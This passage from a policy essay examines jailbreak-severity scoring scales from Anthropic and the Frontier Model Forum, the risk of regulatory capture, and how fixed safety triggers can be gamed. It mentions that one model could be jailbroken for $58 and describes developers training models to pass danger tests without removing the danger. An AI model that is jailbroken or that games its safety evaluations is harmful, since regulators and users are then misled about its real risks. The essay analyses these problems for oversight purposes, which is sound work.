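Adding the scores is consistent with treating risk as probability multiplied by harm if each extra point multiplies the danger. Anthropic does intend each level to be several times more serious than the one below. But adding them also assumes that a point for discoverability increases the danger about as much as a point for capability gain. Nobody has compared the scores with actual attacks, so the scale is itself unvalidated.

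Assessors can use their judgement to raise the final level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer couldn't fix it soon. This is a sensible precaution when missed harms are much worse than false alarms. But an assessor who thinks the formula exaggerates a risk can lower the level only by challenging one of the four scores. A government that bases a severe restriction on the final level should therefore also publish the level before any adjustment.

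The baseline changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is the right way to measure marginal risk, but it creates a problem when the existing tools include other companies' badly protected models. If an attacker can unlock Grok for $58, a jailbreak of a better-protected model may add little and score lower because of xAI's weak safeguards. An assessor could calculate the score with and without such models to show whether one model or several need fixing.

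Critics also worry about who is writing the scale. The Ukrainian report *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ* (Компьютерное Обозрение) relays Politico's account that Anthropic and the White House began drafting common criteria while the order was still in force. Techzine warns that letting Anthropic lay the groundwork could lock in its advantage and lead to a kind of regulatory capture. Anthropic's influence over the criteria is documented, but its experts also know a great deal about jailbreaks, so a standard written without them might be worse.

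In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released its own version. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's, though the outlet couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped write it. Assessors score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria similar to Anthropic's, and the capability gain sets upper and lower limits on the final rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the system before then. According to Kumari's *Explained*, it will also try the system on different jailbreaks. Having more companies as authors makes it harder for one to gain an advantage, but all of them are companies that a future rule might restrict.

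Neither scale specifies what a government should do about a given score. A CJS-3 jailbreak could lead to a quick fix, staged access or a suspension, depending on the drawbacks of each. Until someone connects scores to restrictions, officials have a common vocabulary but as much discretion as before. The scales also leave out propensities, so they would not have helped anyone decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

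### Gaming and unforeseen dangers

Fixed triggers have two weaknesses. A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass without making it safer, and the list of triggers may not cover a new danger.

Gaming the test weakens a clean result in the same way as concealment. If developers trained half the detectable dangerous models to pass the test without removing the danger, the probability of danger after a clean result would again be 0.75% instead of 0.25%. Testers can make gaming harder by publishing the trigger but keeping the test questions private, replacing the questions regularly, and checking whether a model that passes also behaves well on tasks its developer has never seen. Making the trigger vague doesn't help, because a developer can then argue that any result falls short of it.

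The worry about new dangers is harder to answer. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 frameworks contained no commitment to look for previously unknown risks. Future of Being Human argues that companies tend to keep a risk on their lists if it is measurable, severe, easy to audit and cheap to address compared with what competitors do. A danger could be serious without meeting all of these conditions.

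Officials therefore need some power to act on a finding that nobody anticipated. They could use it for a short, fixed period, publish the reason, and write a proper trigger before the period ends. That trigger would apply to later models. Officials could be tempted to call every finding unprecedented, so someone outside the agency should count how often they use the power. If they use it for most restrictions, the written triggers are having little effect.
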